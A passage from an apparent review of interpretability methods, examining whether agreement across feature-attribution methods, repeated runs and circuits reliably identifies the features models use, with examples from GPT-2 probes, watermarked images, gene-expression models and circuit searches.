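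A feature's effect on GPT-2 was measured by increasing its activation at the last token and recording the change in the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. The table gives the rank correlations across the 116 features for the neural-network probe.

| Attribution method | With integrated gradients | With gradient × input | With the size of the effect | With its direction |
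|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Integrated gradients | – | 0.80 | 0.28 | −0.05 |
| Gradient × input | 0.80 | – | 0.20 | −0.03 |

The methods agreed with each other much more than with the measured effects. After correction for multiple tests, the correlations of 0.28 were statistically significant, but the correlation of 0.20 and all the correlations with direction were not. When Xie and Al-Moubayed changed the activation at every token instead of only the last one, none of the correlations for this probe was significant.

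For the linear probe, the three methods are mathematically identical. Each gives feature j the average score

wⱼ × (average activation in the explained sentences − average activation in the background sentences),

where wⱼ is the probe's weight. Their perfect agreement therefore carries no information about whether the scores are right. Treating them as separate methods also inflates the evidence. The results for the linear probe list four significant correlations out of eight, but three of the four are the same result.

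This formula also suggests a reason the scores did not track direction. The explained sentences and the 100 background sentences are random samples from the same dataset, so the expected difference between their averages is zero. The sign of a feature's average score then depends mostly on whether those 100 sentences happened to activate it more or less than usual. The linear probe's raw weights don't involve this subtraction, and their correlation with direction was 0.41.

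Exact SHAP scores cancel in the same way for nonlinear models, because swapping the explained row with the background row reverses the sign of every score. All three methods also used the same 100 background sentences, so some of their agreement on the neural-network probe may reflect chance properties of that sample, which new background samples would expose.

Scores for individual sentences avoid this cancellation, but they still correlated only weakly with the effects of removing features. Xie and Al-Moubayed removed the features active in each of 100 sentences, one at a time. For the linear probe, SHAP's average rank correlation was 0.20 with the size of the effect and 0.14 with its direction. For the neural-network probe, the correlations were 0.08 and 0.09.

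The probe is another source of error that the methods share. The attribution methods explained the probe's output, but Xie and Al-Moubayed deliberately measured effects on GPT-2's next word, to test whether the features matter to the language model. A probe can use information that the language model ignores (*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, 2026). For the linear probe, a feature's SHAP score for a single sentence is exactly the change in the probe's output when the feature moves from its background average to its value in that sentence. The weak match with GPT-2 therefore shows that three methods can agree about a probe and still be a poor guide to the language model, not that SHAP misdescribed the probe.

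Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew which word had changed the sentiment. In one test, they added a clause such as "it was wonderful" to a sentence with no sentiment words. In another, they deleted the only sentiment word. They checked whether features whose activation had changed ranked above randomly chosen features by attribution score.

SHAP had an AUC of 0.792 for added words but 0.520 for deleted words, barely better than guessing. GPT-2's preference moved in the expected direction for 70% of additions and 77% of deletions, so deletions did affect the model.

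Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. The position of the edit may also matter, because added words always came at the end of the sentence, where the experimenters read the features, while deleted words could be anywhere. Either way, an analyst who relied on these scores would often miss the features that a deletion affected. The experiments cover one small model, one layer and one task, so the exact figures may not carry over to other systems.

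### Training a model so that its explanations agree

If agreement were a reliable sign of a good explanation, increasing it should reduce the number of irrelevant features. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) allows a rough check of this. In it, Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues trained neural networks on tabular data with an extra objective that rewarded agreement between the plain gradient and integrated gradients.

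Agreement rose for other pairs of methods too. On California house prices, SmoothGrad and LIME ranked 56% of feature pairs in the same order before the change and 79% after it. Accuracy fell from 84.9% to 83.2%.

Schwarzschild and colleagues worried that the networks might achieve agreement by making every explanation uninformative. To test this, they doubled the number of features by adding random numbers and counted how often at least one of these junk features ranked in the top five. If the rankings were random, this would happen more than 98% of the time. The table gives the percentages for ordinary training first, then for agreement training.

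| Attribution method | Bank marketing | California housing | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 30.4 → 25.1 | 22.6 → 21.2 | 11.8 → 9.1 |
| SHAP | 17.1 → 12.0 | 8.7 → 20.4 | 16.0 → 9.5 |
| Gradient | 1.1 → 0.1 | 0.0 → 1.4 | 4.0 → 1.7 |
| Input × gradient | 43.2 → 34.9 | 24.8 → 25.9 | 15.8 → 8.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 1.4 | 0.9 → 0.8 |
| SmoothGrad | 43.1 → 0.1 | 0.3 → 0.9 | 6.8 → 3.1 |

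After agreement training, junk features became less common in the explanations in 12 of the 18 cases, but on the housing data they became more common for five of the six methods. Schwarzschild and colleagues concluded that the training had not corrupted the explanations. That is a fair reading of the table as a whole, but the housing results show that junk features can become more common even as agreement increases.

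A junk feature in the top five is not always a serious error. The datasets had only six or seven real features, so a junk feature in fifth place may have displaced one that hardly mattered. A network can also learn to rely slightly on a junk feature's random values, in which case the explanation would be correct to include it. Replacing each junk feature with fresh random values and checking whether the output changes would distinguish these cases.

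### False alarms about tags and watermarks

People often use attribution maps to check whether an image classifier relies on something it shouldn't, such as a hospital tag. In Adebayo and colleagues' tests, all four attribution methods highlighted the tag even for models that didn't rely on it, so keeping only the features that most of the methods highlight would probably keep the tag.

The researchers also compared maps of the same tagged image from a model that used the tag and a model that did not. The similarity ranged from 0.45 to 0.73, where 1 means identical. They left a method called TCAV out of this comparison because it instead measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept, which the user defines with examples such as images with tags. TCAV gave fewer false alarms, but the user has to suspect the tag before testing for it.

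Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 participants how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 to 5. When the classifier relied on a spurious signal, the median rating was 4 with no explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad, whether or not participants had been warned about such signals. Only warned participants who saw TCAV results clearly rejected the classifier, with a median rating of 2.

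In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) objected to the similarity measure. They compared heatmaps for models that used a spurious signal with heatmaps for models that did not. Artificial heatmaps of pure noise had a similarity of 0.996, and ideal heatmaps, which highlighted the signal only when a model used it, had a similarity of 0.990. Two maps can therefore be very similar without carrying the same information. Adebayo and colleagues had found almost no similarity between random images, so the measure probably depends on how the experimenter scales the maps.

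Cardozo and colleagues replaced the measure with a trained classifier. They trained 100 image models that used a spurious signal and 100 that did not, then trained the classifier to tell the two groups apart from their heatmaps. On models it had not seen, it was right 72% to 83% of the time, depending on the signal, compared with 50% for guessing. The heatmaps did contain information about the models, though often in patterns that people cannot see. This approach needs many example models with and without the signal, which are difficult to produce when the signal is unknown.

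Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, ran a larger test of false alarms. They trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs in three versions of the same 9,600 photographs. In the first version, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs. In the second, it appeared on half the photographs of each animal. The third had no watermarks. The networks trained on the first version used the watermark, since their AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when it no longer indicated the animal.

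Clark and colleagues then applied five attribution methods to the same test photographs with and without the watermark. With the watermark present, its area received about twice the average importance, regardless of how the network had been trained. The watermark's presence explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the area's importance. Only 2% to 3% was explained by whether the watermark had been a clue to the animal in training or equally common on cats and dogs. A simple edge-detection filter, which doesn't use the network at all, produced similar maps.

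The researchers trained each version with 25 combinations of data split and random start, so this pattern holds across retraining as well as across methods. A filter requiring recurrence across all five methods and all 25 networks would very likely keep the watermark, even for networks that had learned nothing about the animal from it. The result also weakens the evidence from Bykov and colleagues' strict heatmaps that a watermark on horse photographs kept high relevance. The classifier did use that watermark, but the watermark might have stood out in the heatmap even if the classifier had not used it.

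Some of this importance may be correct. Clark and colleagues judge a feature by whether it carries information about the label, whereas under the intervention standard a feature matters if changing it affects the output. A network may process a watermark to recognize the animal underneath. For networks trained without watermarks, the AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half of the test photographs had one, so the watermarks affected some predictions. Comparing each network's output with and without the watermark would show how much of the importance reflects an effect on the output.

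The methods stopped agreeing when Clark and colleagues reversed the colour coding, so that dark pixels had high values and bright pixels had low ones. The photographs contained the same information, and the networks performed about as well as before. Two methods still gave more importance to the area when the bright watermark was present. Gradient SHAP and one version of LRP now gave it less, as did integrated gradients for networks trained with watermarks. A likely reason is that these three methods multiply by the pixel's value or its distance from a baseline. The methods' earlier agreement had depended partly on the colour coding, which rerunning them would not have changed.

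A comparison between models can cancel an error that affects all of them. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) divides images into blocks, ranks the blocks by importance, and compares the rankings across three models with a permutation test. If an explanation method highlights sharp edges in every model, the comparison largely removes that effect. Clark and colleagues' results suggest that this can work with enough images. The watermark received slightly more importance in networks that had learned to use it than in networks trained on images where it was equally common on cats and dogs, and the difference was statistically significant for all five methods.

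### Many explanations of a complex model

When each explanation of a model reveals little, even a large number of them can fail to reveal how the model behaves. Günther and colleagues prove this under a precise definition of "informative".

Suppose a user knows only that a model belongs to some class of functions, such as all decision trees. The model's prediction for one input rules out every function in the class that gives a different prediction there. An explanation may rule out more functions. It is informative if, for a large enough random sample of other inputs, it has a positive probability of ruling out some combination of predictions on the sample that was possible before the explanation was given.

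Gradients are uninformative in this sense when the user knows only that the model is differentiable. The proof changes the function in a tiny region around the explained input, x₀. For example, adding 0.001 × sin(10,000(x − x₀)) changes the slope at x₀ by 10 but never changes the output by more than 0.001. Such a change can produce almost any slope at x₀, and it leaves the predictions on the sample untouched if it is confined to a small enough interval. Exact SHAP values are similarly uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth.

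The theorem about several explanations covers one method applied to one model at several different inputs. If the paper's results show that a single explanation is uninformative for a class, then any finite number of explanations is also uninformative, with probability 1 over the choice of inputs. Each new explanation only requires another tiny change to the function. The theorem covers gradients, SHAP and ordinary counterfactual explanations, which give an input with a different prediction. It also covers anchors, which are rules that predict the model's output in a region, if the rules are imperfect and their regions do not overlap.

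The theorem does not cover different methods applied to one input, reruns with new seeds, or explanations of retrained models. It still limits what reruns can achieve, because rerunning SHAP many times at best recovers the exact SHAP values, which are uninformative for deep trees. Computing several scores from the same gradient at the same input cannot help either, since the scores contain no more information than that gradient.

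None of this shows that a recurring feature is an artefact. "Informative" here refers to predictions on other inputs, whereas a gradient correctly describes the response to a very small change at x₀, whatever the function does elsewhere. The theorem also concerns what a user can rule out with certainty, and Günther and colleagues leave open whether many explanations could make some functions very unlikely. The explanations become informative once the user knows that the model is simple enough, for example that its trees have limited depth or its gradient cannot change too quickly.

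### Methods that fail in different ways

A defender of the filter can reply that agreement should count for more when the methods fail for different reasons. For example, suppose each of two methods selects a real feature 80% of the time and a given artefact 10% of the time. Each method is then 8 times as likely to select the real feature as the artefact. If their selections are independent, both methods are 0.64/0.01 = 64 times as likely to select the real feature as the artefact. If the second method always copies the first, the ratio stays at 8. If their selections have a correlation of 0.5, it is about 13.

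*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes how the main kinds of explanation method fail. Perturbation methods use inputs unlike the training data. Gradients measure the response to tiny changes, which may differ from the response to the larger changes people care about. Sparse autoencoders learn features that help reconstruct activations but may not affect the output. If so, agreement between a gradient method and a perturbation method is stronger evidence than agreement between two gradient methods, though the two can still share an error if they use the same baseline.

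Each method must also perform better than chance. In *WOMBAT*'s tests, two perturbation methods designed for graph networks mostly performed no better than random scores, while SHAP and several gradient methods did much better. Requiring agreement with a random score would discard real features without making the remaining ones more trustworthy.

The evidence for combining different methods is mostly indirect. Clark and colleagues' five methods disagreed when the colour coding was reversed, which suggests that some differences between methods can expose a shared error. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* traces a prediction to regions of particular training images, and found small-patch shortcuts that ordinary attribution maps missed. This shows that a different kind of method can add information, but it doesn't show that features found by both kinds are more often real.

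In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) tested agreement more directly. They trained classifiers to recognise five kinds of sound, such as applause and birdsong. In some training sets, one kind always came with an unrelated sound. For example, every applause clip also contained laughter. Four of the five classifiers trained this way performed significantly worse when the extra sound was missing, which showed that they had learned to use it.

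To explain a classifier, Bolaños and colleagues masked short segments of each clip to find the parts that affected its output. They kept the most important 10% and silenced the rest. Six audio-language models then described the remaining sound in words, and a separate language model reduced each one's descriptions of 30 clips to five concepts. A concept passed if at least three of the six models had produced it (a threshold of τ = 0.5).

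The filter named three of the four learned shortcuts, including the use of laughter to recognise applause. For the classifier that relied on wind to recognise birds, it returned only "continuous sound". It reported no planted shortcut in the classifiers that had not learned one. By the researchers' scoring, the filter found nine of the ten expected concepts. Four of the individual models found fewer, and a fifth also found nine. The best model found all ten, but nobody could have known in advance which model that would be.

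Some mistakes also passed the filter. Three models described applause as an "explosion", and four described a small dog's bark as "sneezing". A higher threshold would not have fixed this. For the applause classifier trained without laughter, "beep" had four votes, while "applause", "crowd noise" and "explosion" had three each, so requiring four votes would have kept only "beep".

The six models were not fully independent. Three belong to the Flamingo family and two to the Qwen family, so one family could supply all three votes. One language model, also from the Qwen family, wrote every list of concepts and counted the matches. All six models received the same edited clips. Half of the 30 applause clips had music labels, and Bolaños and colleagues think that music cut off abruptly sounded like a beep. Fading the clips in and out might correct that error, but adding a seventh model would not.

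## When does the filter discard genuine features?

The filter can discard a feature that the model depends on, because it treats a low selection frequency as a sign that a feature is an artefact. The simplest reason for such a feature to have a low frequency is that another feature carries the same information.

### Interchangeable features

Suppose a medical dataset records body weight in both kilograms and pounds, and a sparse search needs only one of them. If each run picks one of the two columns at random, each column has about a 6% chance of appearing in at least 14 of 20 runs, which is the number required by a threshold of τ = 0.7. They can't both reach 14, so the filter drops both about 88% of the time. With 100 runs, each column's chance of passing falls to about 1 in 25,000. If the dataset contained only one of the columns, every run would select it. A less important feature with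 no duplicate would usually pass if each run had an 80% chance of selecting it.

The same problem affects any pair of alternatives. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (Bensmail, 2026) points out that two features that each appear in at least a share τ of the runs must appear together in at least 2τ − 1 of them. At τ = 0.7, that is 40% of the runs. A threshold above 0.5 can therefore never keep both of two features that never appear together, such as x₂ and x₃ in the earlier x₁ AND (x₂ OR x₃) example.

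The filter discards fewer genuine features when each run returns a longer list, if the models use both copies of a duplicated signal. Bensmail simulated a dataset with two interchangeable copies of one signal and 18 noise features. Across 50 runs, the first copy's share of the credit ranged from nearly all to almost none, and the noise features received no measurable credit. If each run returned only its top feature, the first copy would appear in roughly 64% to 74% of runs, so it might pass a threshold of 70%, but the second copy would fail. If each run returned two features, both copies would appear in nearly every run.

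### Genes that only some models rank highly

The filter also discards features when the models in the sample differ systematically, as Bensmail's main experiment shows. The task was to distinguish tumours from normal tissue using the activity of 1,000 genes, with data from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public collection. Bensmail split the data into training and test sets in 100 ways and fitted 100 logistic regressions to each split, for 10,000 models in total. Within a split, the models differed only in C, the regularisation setting. A low C means strong regularisation, which pulls the model's weights towards zero.

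Accuracy averaged 98.4% and differed by only 0.21 percentage points between strongly and weakly regularised models, but their LIME explanations ranked different genes highest. When Bensmail averaged the explanations within each group, the gene HMGCS2 was among the top 50 in 73 of the 100 splits for strongly regularised models and in none for weakly regularised models. The gene CCK was among the top 50 in 2 splits for strongly regularised models and in 87 for weakly regularised models.

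Bensmail then simulated 50 analysts who each used ten splits and ten values of C between 0.01 and 10, giving 100 models per analyst. Each analyst kept the genes that ranked in the top 50 in at least a fraction τ of those models. The table shows the average results, including how many of the genes specific to the most strongly regularised models survived, out of 11 under LIME and seven under SHAP.

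| Threshold τ | Genes kept (LIME) | Largest share of them in one model's top 50 (LIME) | Specific genes recovered (LIME) | Specific genes recovered (SHAP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 56 | 0.79 | 46% | 76% |
| 0.7 | 24 | 1.00 | 0% | 11% |
| 0.9 | 11 | 1.00 | 0% | 0% |

At τ = 0.7, at least one fitted model had all 24 surviving genes in its top 50, so the filtered list matched part of a real model's explanation. This is partly because a short list is more likely to fit within one model's top 50. The 24 genes with the highest average scores also all appeared in one model's top 50.

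At τ = 0.3, counting did better than averaging. With lists of 56 genes, counting recovered 46% of the specific genes under LIME and averaging 36%, a difference of about one gene. Under SHAP, the figures were 76% and 69%. Bensmail averaged signed scores, so a gene's positive scores in some models and negative scores in others could cancel out. Averaging absolute scores might narrow the gap. At τ = 0.7 and above, the two methods gave nearly the same results.

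### The grid as a set of voting weights

The analysts' choice of C values largely determined which genes could pass. If the runs come from several groups of models, a feature's overall frequency is

s = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …,

where wᵢ is the share of runs from group i and sᵢ is the feature's frequency within that group. Of the ten C values, one fell in the most strongly regularised range, two in the middle and seven in the weakly regularised range. A gene that only the most strongly regularised models select can therefore never exceed a frequency of 0.1. To pass at τ = 0.7, it would also have to appear in two-thirds of all the other models. A gene that only the weakly regularised models select can just reach 0.7, if every one of them selects it.

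More splits would not change these weights. Weighting the three ranges equally would raise the limit for a gene specific to one range to only 0.33, so the analyst would also need a lower threshold or a separate count for each range.

Averaged scores depend on the grid too. Moving its centre from C = 0.01 to C = 10 cut recovery of the 11 specific genes from 86% to 16%, while accuracy changed by 0.06 percentage points. Bensmail also simulated researchers choosing ten genes for laboratory follow-up after setting aside 25 that all the models shared. The shortlists from these two grids shared 2.4 genes on average.

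Adding other kinds of model made the filter discard even more genuine features. Bensmail pooled the 10,000 logistic regressions with 10,000 neural networks and 10,000 gradient-boosted models, then checked how many of 16 genes specific to strongly regularised logistic regressions the filter kept. At τ = 0.7, it kept 13 of the 16 when applied to the boosted models alone, but only six when applied to the pooled sample. At τ = 0.9, it kept 11 from the boosted models and none from the pooled sample.

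A pooled frequency is an average across classes of model, so a gene can pass the filter in one class and fail in the pooled sample. Suppose 95% of boosted models select a gene, along with 60% of logistic regressions and 20% of neural networks. With equal numbers of each, the pooled frequency is 0.58, and the gene fails at τ = 0.7, although it would pass among the boosted models alone. Every gene that passes in the pooled sample also passes in at least one class by itself, because an average can't be higher than the largest value in it.

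### Are the discarded genes genuine?

The discarded genes can be genuine features of particular models by the intervention standard. This kind of regularisation rarely sets a weight to exactly zero, so changing a gene's value normally changes the output at least slightly, even if the gene is outside the top 50. SHAP was also deterministic for these models, so differences between its explanations within a split came from differences between the models.

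However, a gene can be specific to some models without causing cancer, and Bensmail describes the recurring genes only as reproducible interpretations of the models. There is some evidence that the genes specific to strong regularisation are useful markers. Bensmail compared tumour and normal samples separately at 30 tissue source sites. Ten of the 12 genes most specific to strong regularisation differed in the same direction at most sites, compared with five of the 12 most specific to weak regularisation. Several of the weak-regularisation genes seem to mark tissue type instead. Even a consistent marker can be a consequence of cancer or reflect a different mix of cells in the sample.

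A strict threshold can leave almost no features even when the models predict reasonably well. Bensmail reconstructed a method by Lewis and Kemp (2021) for predicting whether tumours resist radiation, using 22,835 genes from 915 samples, and refitted it on 20 resamples of the patients. The models had an average AUC of 0.81, but two models typically shared only about nine of their top 50 genes. Explaining the same patients with both models did not increase the overlap. At τ = 0.7, the filter kept four genes, and at τ = 0.9 it usually kept none. The models could predict resistance from these data, so an empty consensus set here does not mean that the data contain no signal.

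### Several circuits that all work

Neural networks can also have interchangeable parts. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to search completely. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They tested every possible circuit in it and found many that, on their own, gave the right answer for every input.

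Méloux and colleagues also found several valid interpretations of the same circuit. XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", and these formulas have different intermediate steps. To test whether a network follows a particular formula, an experimenter changes an intermediate value in the formula, makes the matching change to the neurons, and checks whether the outputs still agree. They tested two candidate formulas for XOR, and both passed perfectly, each matching more than one set of neurons.

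Even a complete search with exact interventions may therefore not yield a unique explanation. If a search returns each of three separate working circuits equally often, a majority threshold drops every edge. Méloux and colleagues ask whether an explanation needs to be unique. One working circuit may be enough to predict or control a network, but finding out which algorithm the network uses requires a stricter test to choose between the working circuits.

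### Different mechanisms or different descriptions?

Two circuits with different edges may still describe the same computation. Makou and colleagues tested this with 75 circuits for copying a word from an earlier sequence. They had found these circuits using words from different frequency bands.

Their results show how much the threshold can matter. Edges that appeared under all five word conditions (τ = 1) kept 71% of the full circuits' accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. Requiring only three of the five conditions (τ = 0.6) gives the shared core described earlier, which performed almost as well as the full circuits in the larger models. The stricter threshold had therefore removed edges that the circuits needed.

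Most of the evidence points to one copying mechanism. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of edges recurred in all three samples from the same frequency band, but the circuits worked equally well on one another's test data. Makou and colleagues also took internal activations from a prompt with words from one band and inserted them into a prompt with words from another. In all but the smallest model, the output switched to the first prompt's answer at least 94% of the time. The rate was almost the same when both prompts used words from the same band.

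To check that their tests could detect separate mechanisms, they trained small networks to either copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt and give a memorised answer, depending on a cue. The tests correctly showed that the two behaviours relied on different circuits.

In the largest model, however, circuits found with rarer words scored 92% on common words, while circuits found with common words scored only 72% on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this to the rare-word circuits being larger and containing most of the edges in the common-word circuits. If so, copying rarer words needs some of the extra edges.

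In another test, they report adding the edges specific to one band to the edges shared by all bands, which improved accuracy on every band. But in all five models, the improvement on the original band equals the entire gap in accuracy between the shared edges and the full circuit, so they probably added every edge of that band's circuit outside the shared set, including edges that other bands also used. The test supports the finding that whole circuits work across bands, but it doesn't isolate the effect of edges that only one band uses.

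The answer may differ for other tasks. Makou and colleagues cite Franco and colleagues (2026), who found that circuits for individual indirect-object prompts form families that depend on the sentence template. The circuits for the two groups of verb-agreement templates described earlier also shared almost no edges. Before pooling such circuits, an analyst should test each one on the other group's prompts. A majority vote may find a working core if the circuits transfer well, but it combines parts of different mechanisms if they don't.

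### Features that no run finds

Interchangeable features appear in at least some runs, but a search can miss a feature in every run if that feature has no effect until the search has found the other features it depends on.

Koriche and Bounia (2026) built a test for this in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*. They looked for a small set of features that determines a classifier's output across all inputs. A set's error is the probability that two random inputs agree on every feature in the set but get different labels. A greedy search starts with no features, repeatedly adds the one that reduces the error most, and stops when no single addition reduces it.

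A small version of their test has three relevant features, A, B and C, each randomly 0 or 1. If A is 1, the label is "yes". If A is 0, the label is "yes" when B and C are equal and "no" when they differ. The errors are:

| Features in the set | Error |
|---|---|
| None | 3/8 |
| A | 1/4 |
| A and B | 1/4 |
| A and C | 1/4 |
| A, B and C | 0 |

The greedy search takes A and stops, because adding B or C alone changes nothing. Across ten runs, A would have a frequency of 1, and B and C would have a frequency of 0. Neither running the same search 1,000 times nor lowering the threshold would recover B and C.

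Koriche and Bounia tested this design with 16 features and hidden groups of different sizes. When the group had at least two members, the greedy search stopped after A in 28 of 30 runs. Their own method found the complete set in all 40 runs, including ten with a one-member group. It measures how strongly the output relates to combinations of features rather than judging each feature separately. If B and C each take the value −1 or 1, neither correlates with the output, but their product does. To avoid checking every combination, the method discards whole families of combinations whose total effect is small.

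Koriche and Bounia found a much smaller difference on nine real datasets with 8 to 20 features. The greedy search found the best possible set in 211 of 270 runs, and their method did so in 246. When the greedy search missed the best set, its error was at most 0.018 higher. On five of the datasets, their method took between 4 and 41 minutes to find a set of five features, while the greedy search took less than a second. Their method's guarantee also assumes that the features are independent.

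A backward search is a simpler change that would be enough for the small example. It starts with every feature and removes only those it can drop without raising the error. Removing A, B or C from the complete set raises the error to 1/4, so all three stay. Combining forward and backward searches can therefore reveal features that repeated runs of either one would miss.

### Grouping features before counting

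When two features carry the same information, an analyst can group them and count the runs that contain at least one of them. The two weight columns would then have a group frequency of 1, and the consensus set would include "body weight" without implying that the model needs one particular column.

Bensmail did not test this rule, but one result suggests that correlated genes cause much of the disagreement. Replacing the 1,000 genes with 50 or 100 uncorrelated combinations of them raised the average similarity between explanations from 0.93 to 0.99, where 1 means they point in the same direction. Accuracy changed by no more than 0.4 percentage points. But the replacement also discarded much of the variation in the data, which alone could have made the explanations more similar.

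Grouping makes it easier for artefacts to pass the filter. Suppose each of ten unrelated artefacts enters 5% of runs at random. Each one alone has about a 1 in 90 million chance of reaching τ = 0.5 in 20 runs, as calculated earlier. But a run has a 40% chance of containing at least one of the ten, so the group has about a 25% chance of passing. Larger groups need higher thresholds, or planted fakes in groups of the same size.

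Grouping features by correlation is also imperfect, because it can put a feature the model uses together with one it ignores, and it can miss real alternatives. In the earlier OR example, x₂ and x₃ can replace each other even if they are independent in the data. The sampled explanations can also help identify alternatives, because these rarely appear in the same run even though one or the other appears in nearly every run.

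### Clustering explanations before voting

If the sample mixes different kinds of explanation, an analyst can cluster the explanations and apply the threshold within each cluster. A feature found in 90% of one cluster would then be kept even if that cluster contained only 10% of the runs.

The number of clusters can be misleading. In Bensmail's gene study, a standard clustering method usually found two clusters with LIME and three with SHAP, even though the explanations changed gradually with C. It also found two clusters on average after Bensmail shuffled the tumour labels, when the models had learned nothing useful. In the simulation with two copies of one signal, it found five clusters that differed only in how they divided the credit between the copies.

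When a known setting explains why the runs differ, it is safer to group the runs by that setting. Bensmail divided the models into three ranges of C, averaged the LIME explanations for each range and split, and took the top 50 genes from each average. Bensmail then kept the genes that appeared in at least 70% of splits.

| Regularisation | Genes kept | Genes kept only in this range |
|---|---|---|
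| Strongest | 45 | 11 |
| Intermediate | 37 | 2 |
| Weakest | 30 | 4 |

All three ranges shared 25 genes. Reporting the shared and range-specific genes separately preserves information that one pooled count loses. But this procedure defines the range-specific genes, so finding them here does not confirm that they matter biologically.

### Counting sets of features

Counting complete sets of features records which features occur together. *CFIRE* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to combine explanations of many different inputs. For each class that a model predicts, it collects the important features of every input in that class and looks for combinations that recur. It ignores a combination if adding another feature would leave its count unchanged, because the larger combination already covers the same explanations.

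Their example has six explanations, in which the letters stand for features: {b,c,e}, {a,b,d,e} twice, {a,b,c,e}, {a,b,c,d,e} and {b,c,d}. Counting single features at τ = 0.7 keeps only b and e. Counting combinations at τ = 0.5 keeps seven, including {a,b,d,e} and {b,c,e}, each found in three explanations. These two sets show that c and d usually appear in different combinations.

A set can't recur more often than its rarest member, so this method needs a lower threshold. In x₁ AND (x₂ OR x₃), each complete set has a frequency of about 0.5. Müller and colleagues used τ = 0.01, which would let many occasional artefacts through. After counting, CFIRE therefore turns each set into rules about the features' values, checks them against the model's predictions, and selects a small number of rules that cover the class.

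Müller and colleagues tested CFIRE on 700 neural networks, 50 for each of 14 datasets. For all but 13 networks, CFIRE produced at least one rule for every class and predicted the network's output better than chance. These tests measure whether the rules reproduce a network's predictions, but not whether the network uses the features in the rules.

The choice of attribution method still affected the rules. For one network that predicted blood donation, the LIME-based rules used the amount donated and how recently the person had donated. The rules based on integrated gradients also used the time since the first donation. Both sets of rules matched the network's predictions almost equally well. CFIRE counts combinations across inputs and has not been tested as a filter for repeated runs on one input. It therefore shows how to preserve alternatives, but not how well such a filter removes artefacts.

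### Reporting contested features

Bensmail recommends publishing the discarded alternatives and the range of settings along with the final list. Removing one of two correlated genes may be reasonable when the biology is well understood, but in exploratory work it determines which gene other researchers will investigate. A separate list of contested features would keep both genes visible without treating them as established findings.

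Such a list is more useful if it also gives the likely reason each feature appeared in only some of the runs. The analyst can look for a possible reason in the original runs and then test it.

| Pattern in the runs | Possible reason | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Two features rarely appear together, but nearly every run has one of them | They can replace each other | Change each one alone, then both together |
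| A feature recurs at one setting or with one type of prompt | The models or mechanisms differ | Count separately for each group, then test whether the explanation transfers |
| A feature often falls just below the cut-off | The list is too short | Allow more features per run |
| A feature appears irregularly, with no obvious pattern | It is an artefact or has a weak effect | Change it on inputs that the search did not use |

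Changing features one at a time is not enough for the first pattern. In the earlier OR example, an analyst who tested x₂ and x₃ separately would wrongly conclude that neither mattered.
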